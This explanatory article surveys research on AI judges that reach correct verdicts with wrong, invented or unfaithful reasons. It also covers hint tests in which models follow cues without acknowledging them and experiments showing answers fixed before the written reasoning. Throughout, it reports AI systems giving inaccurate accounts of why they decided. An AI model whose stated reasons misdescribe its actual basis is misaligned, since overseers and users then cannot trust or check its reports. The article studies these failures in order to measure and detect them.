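# When AI judges of AI outputs give confident reasons that are wrong

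## What an AI judge produces and how its reasons can be wrong

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. It receives a piece of work, such as an answer, a proof or a change to a program, along with instructions on what counts as good, and returns a written assessment. Researchers also use the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), "verifier", "grader" and "generative reward model". People use AI judges mainly because they cost less than human judges. For *PRIMEAPE*, a test of AI judges in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid people about $25 an hour to compare pairs of answers. Each comparison took twelve minutes on average, so it cost about $5, and a training run can require a huge number of such assessments.

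Developers often use AI judges to score benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Many benchmark questions have no answer key, so an AI judge grades the answers, and its tendencies affect the rankings.

In training, the judge's output becomes the reward, the number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for questions without a single right answer. The judge receives a list of weighted criteria and marks each one true or false for the model's answer. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights, and the calculation doesn't use any explanation the judge wrote. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the judge marks the first and third criteria true, the reward is 7/10.

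Proofs and computer programs can look right and still fail, so they need separate checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that lists the problems it finds in a mathematical proof and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. A programmer who gets a comment from such a reviewer needs the reason as much as the verdict in order to know where to look.

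Judges also flag bad outputs in products already in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal judge, Safety Reasoner, that screens the output of the company's image and video generators and blocks unsafe results in real time. In some launches, this kind of screening used up to 16 percent of total computing power.

### Verdict, reasons and confidence

A judge can return up to three things. The verdict is a decision to accept or reject, a score, or a preference between two outputs. The reasons are the text the judge gives to support the verdict. Confidence is how sure the judge is, or appears to be. The judge sometimes states it as a number. Otherwise, people infer it from the tone of the text or from repeated runs. For example, Shao and colleagues check a proof 64 times and take 64 passes as a sign that the proof is correct.

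The order of the verdict and the reasons matters because a language model writes from beginning to end. Reasons that come before the verdict can make it better or worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can make a weaker judge's verdict inaccurate too. Reasons that come after the verdict cannot have influenced it, though they may still describe what did. Asking for reasons does not reliably improve the verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that small models judged about 10 percentage points more accurately when they reasoned at length before deciding, but Mikhailov and colleagues asked twelve judges for a short justification of each verdict and saw no consistent gain in agreement with people.

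An invented example shows how the three parts can come apart. A model has to prove that when two positive numbers x and y multiply to 1, their sum is never less than 2. It hands in seven steps:

1. Let x and y be positive numbers with xy = 1.
2. The task is to find the smallest value of x + y.
3. It is enough to write the sum in terms of x alone.
4. Dividing xy = 1 by x gives y = 1/x.
5. The sum is therefore x + 1/x, and its derivative is 1 − 1/x².
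6. For positive x, the derivative is zero only at x = 1, where the sum is 2.
7. So 2 is the smallest value of the sum.

The claim is true, but step 7 of the proof has a gap. A zero derivative means the curve is momentarily flat, which can happen at a peak as well as a trough. The same argument would "prove" that −2 is the smallest value of −x − 1/x, when it is the largest. The proof needed one more line to show that the original sum grows on either side of x = 1.

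Suppose an AI judge rejects the proof with 95 percent confidence and gives the reason that step 4 divides by x without ruling out that x is zero. The judge is right to reject the proof, but its reason is false because x is positive by step 1.

In this case the verdict was right even though the reasons were wrong. A judge can also give a correct reason and a wrong verdict, for example by correctly praising the derivative in step 5 and then accepting the proof with a cautious 55 percent confidence. Or the confidence can be the only thing wrong, as when a judge rejects the proof because of step 7 but reports only a 50 percent chance of being right. A single verdict is rarely enough to show that a confidence figure is wrong, so researchers test confidence over many verdicts, for instance by checking whether those given at 90 percent are right nine times in ten.

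A verdict can be wrong by passing bad work (a false acceptance) or failing good work (a false rejection). The judge that accepts the seven steps makes a false acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026) gives an example of false rejection in which judges marked down correct solutions to competition problems for using unusual notation.

A reason is sound if it is true of the work and supports the verdict. The verdict can be right or wrong, and the reasons can be sound or unsound, so there are four cases. The faulty proof can illustrate all of them.

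| | Reasons sound | Reasons unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | Reject: step 7 takes a flat point for a minimum without showing that it is one | Reject: step 4 divides by a number that may be zero |
| **Verdict wrong** | Accept: the derivative in step 5 is correct, and the sum really is never less than 2 | Accept: step 7 holds because a flat point is always a minimum |

An AI judge can give sound reasons for a wrong verdict, because a reason can count in favor of a verdict without settling it. For example, a correct derivative counts in favor of a proof but cannot make up for a gap two steps later.

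There is no sharp line for how much support a reason must give, and some real cases are borderline. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared two sets of ads, and both preferred the second set, as a human expert had. The larger model, o3, pointed out that the first set broke the limit and never named the product. The smaller model, o3-mini, cited the second set's emoji and its heading, which labelled the ads as under 100 characters. The heading does exist, but it is poor evidence that the ads obey the limit, and o3-mini gave no sign of having counted the characters.

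### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

A reason's soundness depends on the work being judged. A reason is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the judge's verdict, whether or not it is sound. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The complaint about step 4 is quite plausible, since dividing by zero is a classic mistake and a hurried reader might accept the complaint without checking it.

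Neither soundness nor faithfulness implies the other. Suppose the seven-step proof arrives with a label saying that a small, weak model wrote it. The label is a cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict. The judge rejects the proof because of the label and would have accepted the same steps if the label had named a stronger model, but it gives the gap in step 7 as its reason. That reason is sound but not faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a correct explanation can still misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion in a different way.

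If there were no label and the division in step 4 caused the rejection, the judge would have accepted a version of the proof that began with y = 1/x. Its complaint about step 4 would then faithfully report its mistaken reason for rejecting the proof. If the label caused the rejection and the judge complained about step 4 anyway, the complaint would be wrong about both the proof and the cause of the rejection.

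Soundness is also easier to check than faithfulness. Anyone who can follow the algebra can check whether the complaint about step 4 is sound by rereading steps 1 and 4. Whether the complaint is faithful depends on what went on inside the judge, which nobody observes directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

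### The kinds of wrong reason

For someone deciding whether to rely on a verdict, a wrong reason is first of all an unsound one. The complaint about step 4 is an invented flaw, a fault that the work does not have. AI judges of code also invent flaws. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons that five models gave for rejecting correct programs. Some reasons relied on requirements the task never stated, and others predicted a crash without evidence. A judge may also invent the rules it is supposed to apply. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning of these two safety judges can contain language that does not reflect the policy they were given.

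Training can fail to penalize a judge for inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues at first set their judge's reward to 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's. A judge that gave a flawed proof the same score as the expert therefore received the full reward, even if every flaw it listed was invented.

In the rejection that blames step 4, the judge also misses a real flaw in step 7. Missed flaws do more harm when the judge accepts the work, because then the reader has nothing to follow up. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges catch answers that cite a document after a newer one has replaced it. It uses the term "bare pass" for the extreme case, in which the judge's reply to a faulty answer contains no finding. It counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the right document and says that it has been replaced, so a judge that flags the document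 for a "content error" gets no credit.

Some reasons name a real flaw and give it far too much weight. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians check whole proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One of their examples is an AI-written proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 makes a fatal error, the same one as step 7 of the invented proof, by treating a stationary point as a minimum without first proving that a minimum exists. A judge that rejected this proof over the signs alone would have found a real error and reached the right verdict, but missed the reason the proof fails. When the work is good, the same strictness leads to false rejections. In Kong and colleagues' tests,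 GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrongly rejected valid proofs 95 times, 94 of them because it marked too strictly, for example by treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error.

A vague reason gives the reader nothing to check. "The argument lacks rigor" fits the seven-step proof, but it would also fit many other proofs, and the reader can't tell from it where the problem is. In Jin and Chen's study, nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, and the judges often gave no input on which the program would fail. If they had been required to give one, they could not have made many of those claims.

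The last kind is a reason that contradicts the verdict. Jin and Chen found this in two models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mostly contradicted itself by rejecting programs it described as correct, whereas Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did so by accepting programs while listing their defects. A reader or another model can catch such contradictions without looking at the work being judged. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check whether each critique supported its verdict, and found that critique and verdict generally agreed more often when the judge wrote the verdict first.

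Passing such a check proves little, though, because a false reason can still fit the verdict, as the complaint about step 4 fits a rejection. Mikhailov and colleagues had a language model work out which of two answers each judge's reasons favored, then compared the result with the judge's own choice and with people's choices. A judge's reasons could match its own choice even when that choice differed from people's.

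Whether a reason counts as wrong depends on how it is graded. Kong and colleagues require a judge to identify the same faulty step as the expert, for materially the same reason, with support in the text of the proof. They use a meta-verifier, a second model that checks the judge's reasons instead of the original work, to grade the match at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0. The judge that blamed step 4 would get 0.5 because it correctly rejected the proof but missed the fatal error. Jin and Chen compare the judge's diagnosis with a label for the type of bug, which can be harsh. One of their programs counts the digits of a number in a loop that stops at 12 when it should stop at 0. The judge identified that condition and gave 0 as the correct stopping point. Its diagnosis still counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the official label was a misused value. Most programmers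 could have fixed the bug from that explanation, so a count of wrong reasons may include some that would not mislead anyone.

The complaint about step 4 is not one of those. Someone who follows it up finds nothing wrong with the division, and then has no valid reason for either the rejection or the 95 percent figure. The judge may have reacted to the real gap and described it badly. It may equally have reacted to a label, or tend to find fault with everything. How much should we trust its verdict when its reason is wrong?

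## How often the verdict is right and the reasons are wrong

To count these cases, researchers need to know both the correct verdict and what would count as a good reason for it. Most tests of AI judges record only the verdict. In 2026, four research groups published measurements of both, for mathematical proofs, everyday chatbot answers, short answers with one planted error, and security flaws in software. The share of right verdicts with a faulty reason ranged from about a tenth to well over half, partly because some tasks were much harder than others and partly because each group counted something different.

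### Rejected proofs

Kong and colleagues' VerifierBench contains 888 expert-checked proofs that AI models wrote for university-level problems. A judge sees the problem and the proof but not the experts' notes, and has to list the errors it finds. An empty list counts as accepting the proof.

The researchers gave every judge two scores. The first counts only verdicts, and the second uses the meta-verifier's grades for how well the judge's list of errors matches the experts' notes. A correct rejection earns 1 if the judge finds the fatal error and every smaller error before it, and adds no serious false complaint. It earns 0.75 if the judge finds the fatal error but misses a smaller one or adds a few minor false complaints. It earns 0.5 if the judge misses the fatal error or lists it among many false complaints. A wrong verdict earns 0.

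At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs. When reasons counted too, its score fell to 55.1 percent. Since 55.1 is three-quarters of 73.3, it looks as if a quarter of the correct rejections had bad reasons. But a correct rejection with a bad reason still earns half a point, so the two scores only reveal the average grade of a correct rejection, which is 55.1/73.3, or about 0.75. If p is the share of correct rejections that earned 0.5, and b is the share that earned 0.75, then

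0.5p + 0.25b = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

Many combinations of p and b satisfy this equation. At one extreme, p is 0.5 and b is 0, so half the correct rejections missed or buried the fatal error and the other half were perfect. At the other, p is 0 and b is 1, so every correct rejection found the fatal error but had some smaller fault. Between 0 and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's correct rejections therefore had seriously wrong reasons, and at least half fell short in some way.

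The same calculation gives an upper limit for each of the other judges:

| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Score when reasons count | Average grade of a correct rejection | Upper limit on seriously wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, one setting lower | 73.8% | 53.6% | 0.73 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 | 42% |
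| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 0.77 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.83 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 | 15% |

Only one row, GPT-5.5 at its second setting, also has a lower limit above zero. Its average was below 0.75, which is possible only if some rejections earned 0.5. At least 9 percent of the rejections must have earned that score.

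Claude Opus 4.8 let through more than 60 percent of the invalid proofs, but when it did reject one, its reasons usually matched the experts'. It may have caught only the plainest errors, which are also the easiest to describe, but that can't be the whole explanation. gpt-oss-120b rejected almost the same share of invalid proofs, and its reasons got a clearly lower grade, even though it was also the meta-verifier and so was grading itself.

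Scores on valid proofs barely changed when reasons counted. GPT-5.5 scored 78.9 percent both times, and the largest change for any judge was 2.6 points. Under the grading rules, accepting a valid proof earns full marks whatever the judge wrote, so these scores don't show that judges give better reasons when they accept a proof. The meta-verifier has little to compare, because the judge's list of errors is empty and the experts' notes on a valid proof contain no flaw. A judge could accept a sound proof because of a theorem that the proof never uses and still earn a 1. VerifierBench therefore measures wrong reasons only for rejections, and the rate for acceptances could be higher or lower.

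Some features of the test make judges look worse than they are. If a judge spots a real error that comes before the first fatal one and that the experts missed, the test counts it as a false complaint. Kong and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the experts to note every relevant problem up to the first fatal error, instead of stopping at the first small slip. They also chose difficult proofs. They had a model check each candidate several times, removed the proofs that were trivial to judge, and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Judges would probably give better reasons on ordinary homework. The meta-verifier seems to add little error, since it agreed with human experts on 96.7 percent of its grades.

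### Matching a human critic point by point

A flawed proof usually has one decisive error, but a choice between two chatbot answers often depends on several small points that people may weigh differently. For such choices, Wang and colleagues measured how many of a human critic's points the judge also made, which they call rationale consistency.

The researchers started from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers in which human annotators explained their preferences. They drew 250 cases each from general conversation, programming, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into single points. It kept specific criticisms that the comments supported, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks, such as a comment that one answer was better overall. The researchers kept only cases with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37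 per case.

The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. To keep a judge from scoring well just by writing more, every judge gives the same number of reasons, for instance five. Another model scores how well each human point matches one of the judge's reasons, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match, with steps of a quarter in between. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single sweeping complaint can't count several times. If case k has n_k human points, and S_k is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows, then

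rationale consistency = (1/N) × (S_1/n_1 + S_2/n_2 + … + S_N/n_N)

where N is the number of cases. This is a form of recall, meaning the share of what was there to find that the judge found.

Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the same set of advertisements for Tips as the human critic, but their reasons differed. The critic objected that the first set never named the product, used hashtags, and broke the 100-character limit, and that the second set left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 made three of these four points, including the one against the set it preferred, and scored 3/4. o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading, and scored 0/4.

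A judge can also earn partial credit for a point. In a case about fan fiction, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1 both chose the same story as the human critic. The critic made three points, one of which was that the rejected story confused readers by giving a new dragon the name of an established character, Hinata. DeepSeek-R1 made all three points. Gemini remarked that the story had "a Hinata dragon" but didn't explain why this was a problem. It earned 0.25 for that point and nothing for the other two, so it scored 0.25/3, or about 8 percent.

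Wang and colleagues ran this test on 19 models. The models were similarly accurate, agreeing with human preferences roughly 76 to 82 percent of the time, but their rationale consistency varied much more. The best models reached only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3 although the two were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, but its rationale consistency was much lower.

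A score of 0.4 means that the judge missed, on average, 60 percent of the human critic's points, not that 60 percent of its reasons were wrong. The metric doesn't measure whether the judge's other reasons were true. A judge that correctly praises the better answer gets no credit for it, because the human list contains only criticisms. If the critic made seven points and the judge may give only five reasons, the judge can score at most 5/7. A second human critic might also score well below 1, since careful readers notice different things. The average also includes cases in which the judge chose the wrong answer. The metric is better suited to comparing judges than to counting wrong reasons, and the gap between o3 and o3-mini is stronger evidence than either score alone.

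The comparisons look stable. The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus, though two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a person would match the points the same way. Different annotators also marked a second set of 207 creative-writing cases. The models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

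Wang and colleagues describe judges that give right verdicts but wrong reasons as showing "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Rationale consistency does not measure this. A judge can score low without intending to mislead, simply because it reacts to how an answer looks and doesn't count the characters.

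### Answers with one planted error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of open-ended reasons by planting the errors themselves. They took 2,092 questions with known answers from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers to a few sentences where needed, then wrote a version of each with one error. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overly broad claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained the choice in two to four sentences.

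The researchers took 100 right verdicts from each judge, 700 in all, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether each explanation named the planted error. Sonnet classified 622 as naming it. A human reviewer read the other 78 and decided that ten of them also named the error. The reviewer also read 42 of the 622 and agreed with Sonnet's classification of each. In total, 68 of the 700 right verdicts, slightly less than one in ten, had explanations that did not name the planted error.

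This is the most direct count of the four, but it has weaknesses. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which makes agreement more likely. An explanation that named a different real error counted as a failure, and GPT-4o may have introduced such errors by accident. Also, in the comparisons that produced all 700 explanations, the correct answer was shown first, so a judge that favors the first answer would reach the right verdict without noticing any error.

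These pairs were also easy, and most judges scored above 90 percent on most parts of the test. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at 245 questions that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The share of right verdicts on these questions that also had the right reason ranged from 44.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are based on very few explanations, and the 95 percent interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11 to 78 percent, so they can't be used to rank the judges.

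Counting only a judge's right verdicts can make the judge look better than it is. On the same hard questions, GPT-4o-mini named the planted error 75 percent of the time when its verdict was right. But its verdict was usually wrong, so the verdict and the reason were both right on only an estimated 20.3 percent of the questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 76.9 percent.

### Security flaws in software

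The highest rates come from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), in which models reviewed human-written code for security flaws and did not judge another model's work. The paper opens with a short program that removes an entry from a store, frees its memory, and then reads the entry's name from that freed memory to write a log message. Reading freed memory is a serious security flaw, and a model correctly reported a flaw of this type. But it blamed an earlier line, because an outdated comment there suggested that the line itself removed the entry. A programmer who followed the model's explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

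The researchers first had two security experts read four models' free-form explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each with one vulnerable and one repaired version. The models classified between 46 and 60 percent of the functions correctly, while random guessing would average 50 percent. They named the correct type of flaw in only 3 to 16 percent of the vulnerable functions. Between 19 and 34 percent of the explanations relied on claims that nobody could check from the code supplied, such as what another part of the program would do.

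Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as known security bugs, in 44 percent of its explanations, and 61 percent of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that about 60 percent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In their results, however, the similar figure is a percentage of only the outside facts that models cited, which is a much narrower finding.

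The main experiment tested six models on 851 pairs of functions. Each model had to fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. In the record, the model listed the relevant variables and operations, traced what happens to each piece of memory along each path through the program, checked for each type of flaw, and gave a verdict. An auditing program called VERA then checked the record against the code and for internal consistency, mostly by fixed rules. The table gives the share of records that failed each of five VERA checks.

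| What the record should do | Failed when the verdict was right | Failed when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the relevant variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Refer only to paths it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| Trace every operation it has listed | 31% | 31% |
| Describe changes to memory correctly | 39% | 39% |
| Reach a verdict that fits the trace | 64% | 59% |

The records for right verdicts had as many faults as those for wrong verdicts, and slightly more in the last row. In one record, the model listed a pointer as null, used it in the next step, and still marked the code as free of null-pointer errors.

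The models also made similar mistakes whether or not the flaw was present. In 32.3 percent of the pairs Hu and colleagues could compare, the records for the vulnerable and repaired versions failed exactly the same checks. If a model's reasoning depended on the flaw, repairing it should usually have changed which checks failed. The researchers conclude that the models often reacted to code that merely looked dangerous.

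The percentages in the table probably overstate how many explanations would mislead a programmer. The first check fails a record that leaves out a pointer, even if the pointer has nothing to do with the flaw. Some failures may be mistakes in filling in an unfamiliar form. Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. VERA caught every false change to memory and every contradictory verdict, and raised few false alarms. So the faults it reports are real departures from the rules, but the test can't show how many affect the conclusion.

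The study also compared VERA with an ordinary AI judge that read free-form explanations of the same functions. In 86.8 percent of the cases where VERA found a fault, the AI judge found none. But the two read different texts, and a model may make a mistake in the structured record that it didn't make in its free-form explanation.

### Why harder tasks produce more wrong reasons

Luck accounts for much of the difference between a tenth and more than half. A judge that can't tell whether a piece of work is good can still guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly, but it is very unlikely to guess the exact flaw.

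Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, finds the flaw in 80 of them and guesses on the other 20. About 10 of the guesses will be right, so the judge will have about 90 right verdicts, and it will have reached 11 percent of those without finding the flaw. If the pairs are harder and it finds the flaw in only 20, it will guess on 80 and get about 40 of those right. It will then have reached about 40 of its 60 right verdicts, or two-thirds, without finding the flaw.

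The first case resembles the planted errors, where the judges did well and about a tenth of their right verdicts lacked the right reason. The second resembles the security experts' review. GPT-5.5 classified 60 percent of those functions correctly, the score a reviewer would get by knowing the answer for 20 percent and guessing the rest. It named the correct type of flaw in 16 percent of the vulnerable functions. The rate of wrong reasons on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on an easier or harder one, even for the same judge.

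Real judges rarely guess at random. The kind of heading that o3-mini relied on, for example, may well be more common on ads that really are short. Suppose that in the harder case the judge follows a cue like this whenever it can't find the flaw, and the cue points to the better answer four times in five. The judge then gets 64 of the 80 uncertain pairs right, which raises its accuracy from 60 to 84 percent. But it reaches 64 of its 84 right verdicts, or about three-quarters, without finding the flaw.

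## Why stated reasons may not be what decided the verdict

A judge that chooses between answers by following a cue will still write reasons if the instructions ask for them. It can see the work and has learned from its training text what a review looks like, so it can write about the derivative in step 5 or the wording of an advertisement regardless of what decided its choice. The way a language model produces text doesn't guarantee that its stated reasons match the cause of its verdict.

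A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it turns all the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next token from them. After a judge reads a proof, its activations may already favor rejection before it writes the first word of its assessment. The reasons it writes next can change that leaning or simply fit it.

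Even reasons that do affect the verdict leave a lot out. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many parts of a model work on a problem at the same time, while a written explanation goes one step at a time. They describe a case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup, for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The school method gives the right sum, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't use that method.

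### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a likely cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions and don't involve judging.

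*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) established a method for testing whether a model's explanations include what influenced its answers. In one test, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. Instead, the explanations gave detailed justifications for whichever answer the model had chosen, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

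In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to think at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they also found that when training taught models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. A developer may reward a judge for its verdict alone, and such training does not encourage the judge to report a cue that happens to work.

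Young then repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. For example, Young told the model that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation, or that the answer came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and decided whether the model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

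The models acknowledged 69.7 percent of these hints overall. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4 percent of the time, the professor 53.9 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent.

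These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Classifying the same reasoning by a second method, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6 percent overall and 97.3 percent for the professor. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model explain the gap. Models don't omit what influenced them at any single rate, but in both studies DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left out the hint in at least a quarter of cases.

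Young also compared reasoning models' working notes, which users often don't see, with their final answers. On average, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working notes but 28.6 percent of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that also judged proofs in Kong and colleagues' study, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that a final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves most things out, and a keyword in the notes doesn't show that the hint mattered. Either way, the reasons a judge gives its reader are usually part of the final answer, where such a cue is less likely to appear. Someone who can also read the working notes has a better chance of spotting it.

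### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

Hint tests compare what goes into a model with what comes out. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside instead. They gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On 500 training questions, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and did the same for "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

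w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no")

For each new question, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. They scored the method by how often a randomly chosen "yes" case pointed more closely in that direction than a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 means the measurement predicts the coming answer no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separates the two answers perfectly.

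| Task | Lowest score among the five models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4 percent right without written reasoning and 89.6 percent with it. The models' answers were therefore less settled in advance on the task where reasoning helped most.

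Even when an answer shows up in a model's activations, the model can still change it if the text it reads supports another. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning to reach the answer. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

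The researchers also pushed the models toward wrong answers by adding or subtracting w in their activations as they wrote. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, and the written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One model, pushed toward "yes" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. AI judges make both kinds of mistake when they invent flaws or give reasons that contradict their verdicts. The false complaint about step 4 of the seven-step proof could have arisen in the same way as the claim about Messi, if the judge leaned toward rejecting the proof before it wrote anything.

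The experiment does not show how often this happens without a push. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have partly changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could predict the answer with some success but could seldom change it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked how much the written reasoning constrains the answer. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

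| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Planted errors followed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three sets didn't all receive the same kinds of error, so difficulty explains the result less cleanly than the table suggests. Changing numbers in both easy and hard arithmetic gives better evidence. The model followed 3.9 percent of these errors in school mathematics and 64.5 percent in long multi-step calculations. The general-knowledge subjects all had the same format and the same kinds of error, and their rates ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

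The automatic labels counted some errors as followed when the model hadn't followed them. Two people read a sample of the continuations. On a random subset of the hard reasoning problems, they judged that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. Their figures were 15 percent for general knowledge and 0 percent for school mathematics, so the ranking of the three sets stayed the same. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, which followed more errors on every set. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, trained for reasoning, followed far fewer on the two harder sets, and its rates didn't rise steadily as its accuracy fell.

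If judges behave like this, a mistake in the stated reasons is more likely to have produced the verdict on a hard case than on an easy one. On an easy case, the judge may have reached its verdict without using the faulty step, so the verdict may still be correct. However, Jia and Mu didn't test judges, and they planted the errors themselves. Their method also doesn't show what prompted the reasoning. A judge could reject an output because of the faults it lists, but have started looking for faults because of a label.

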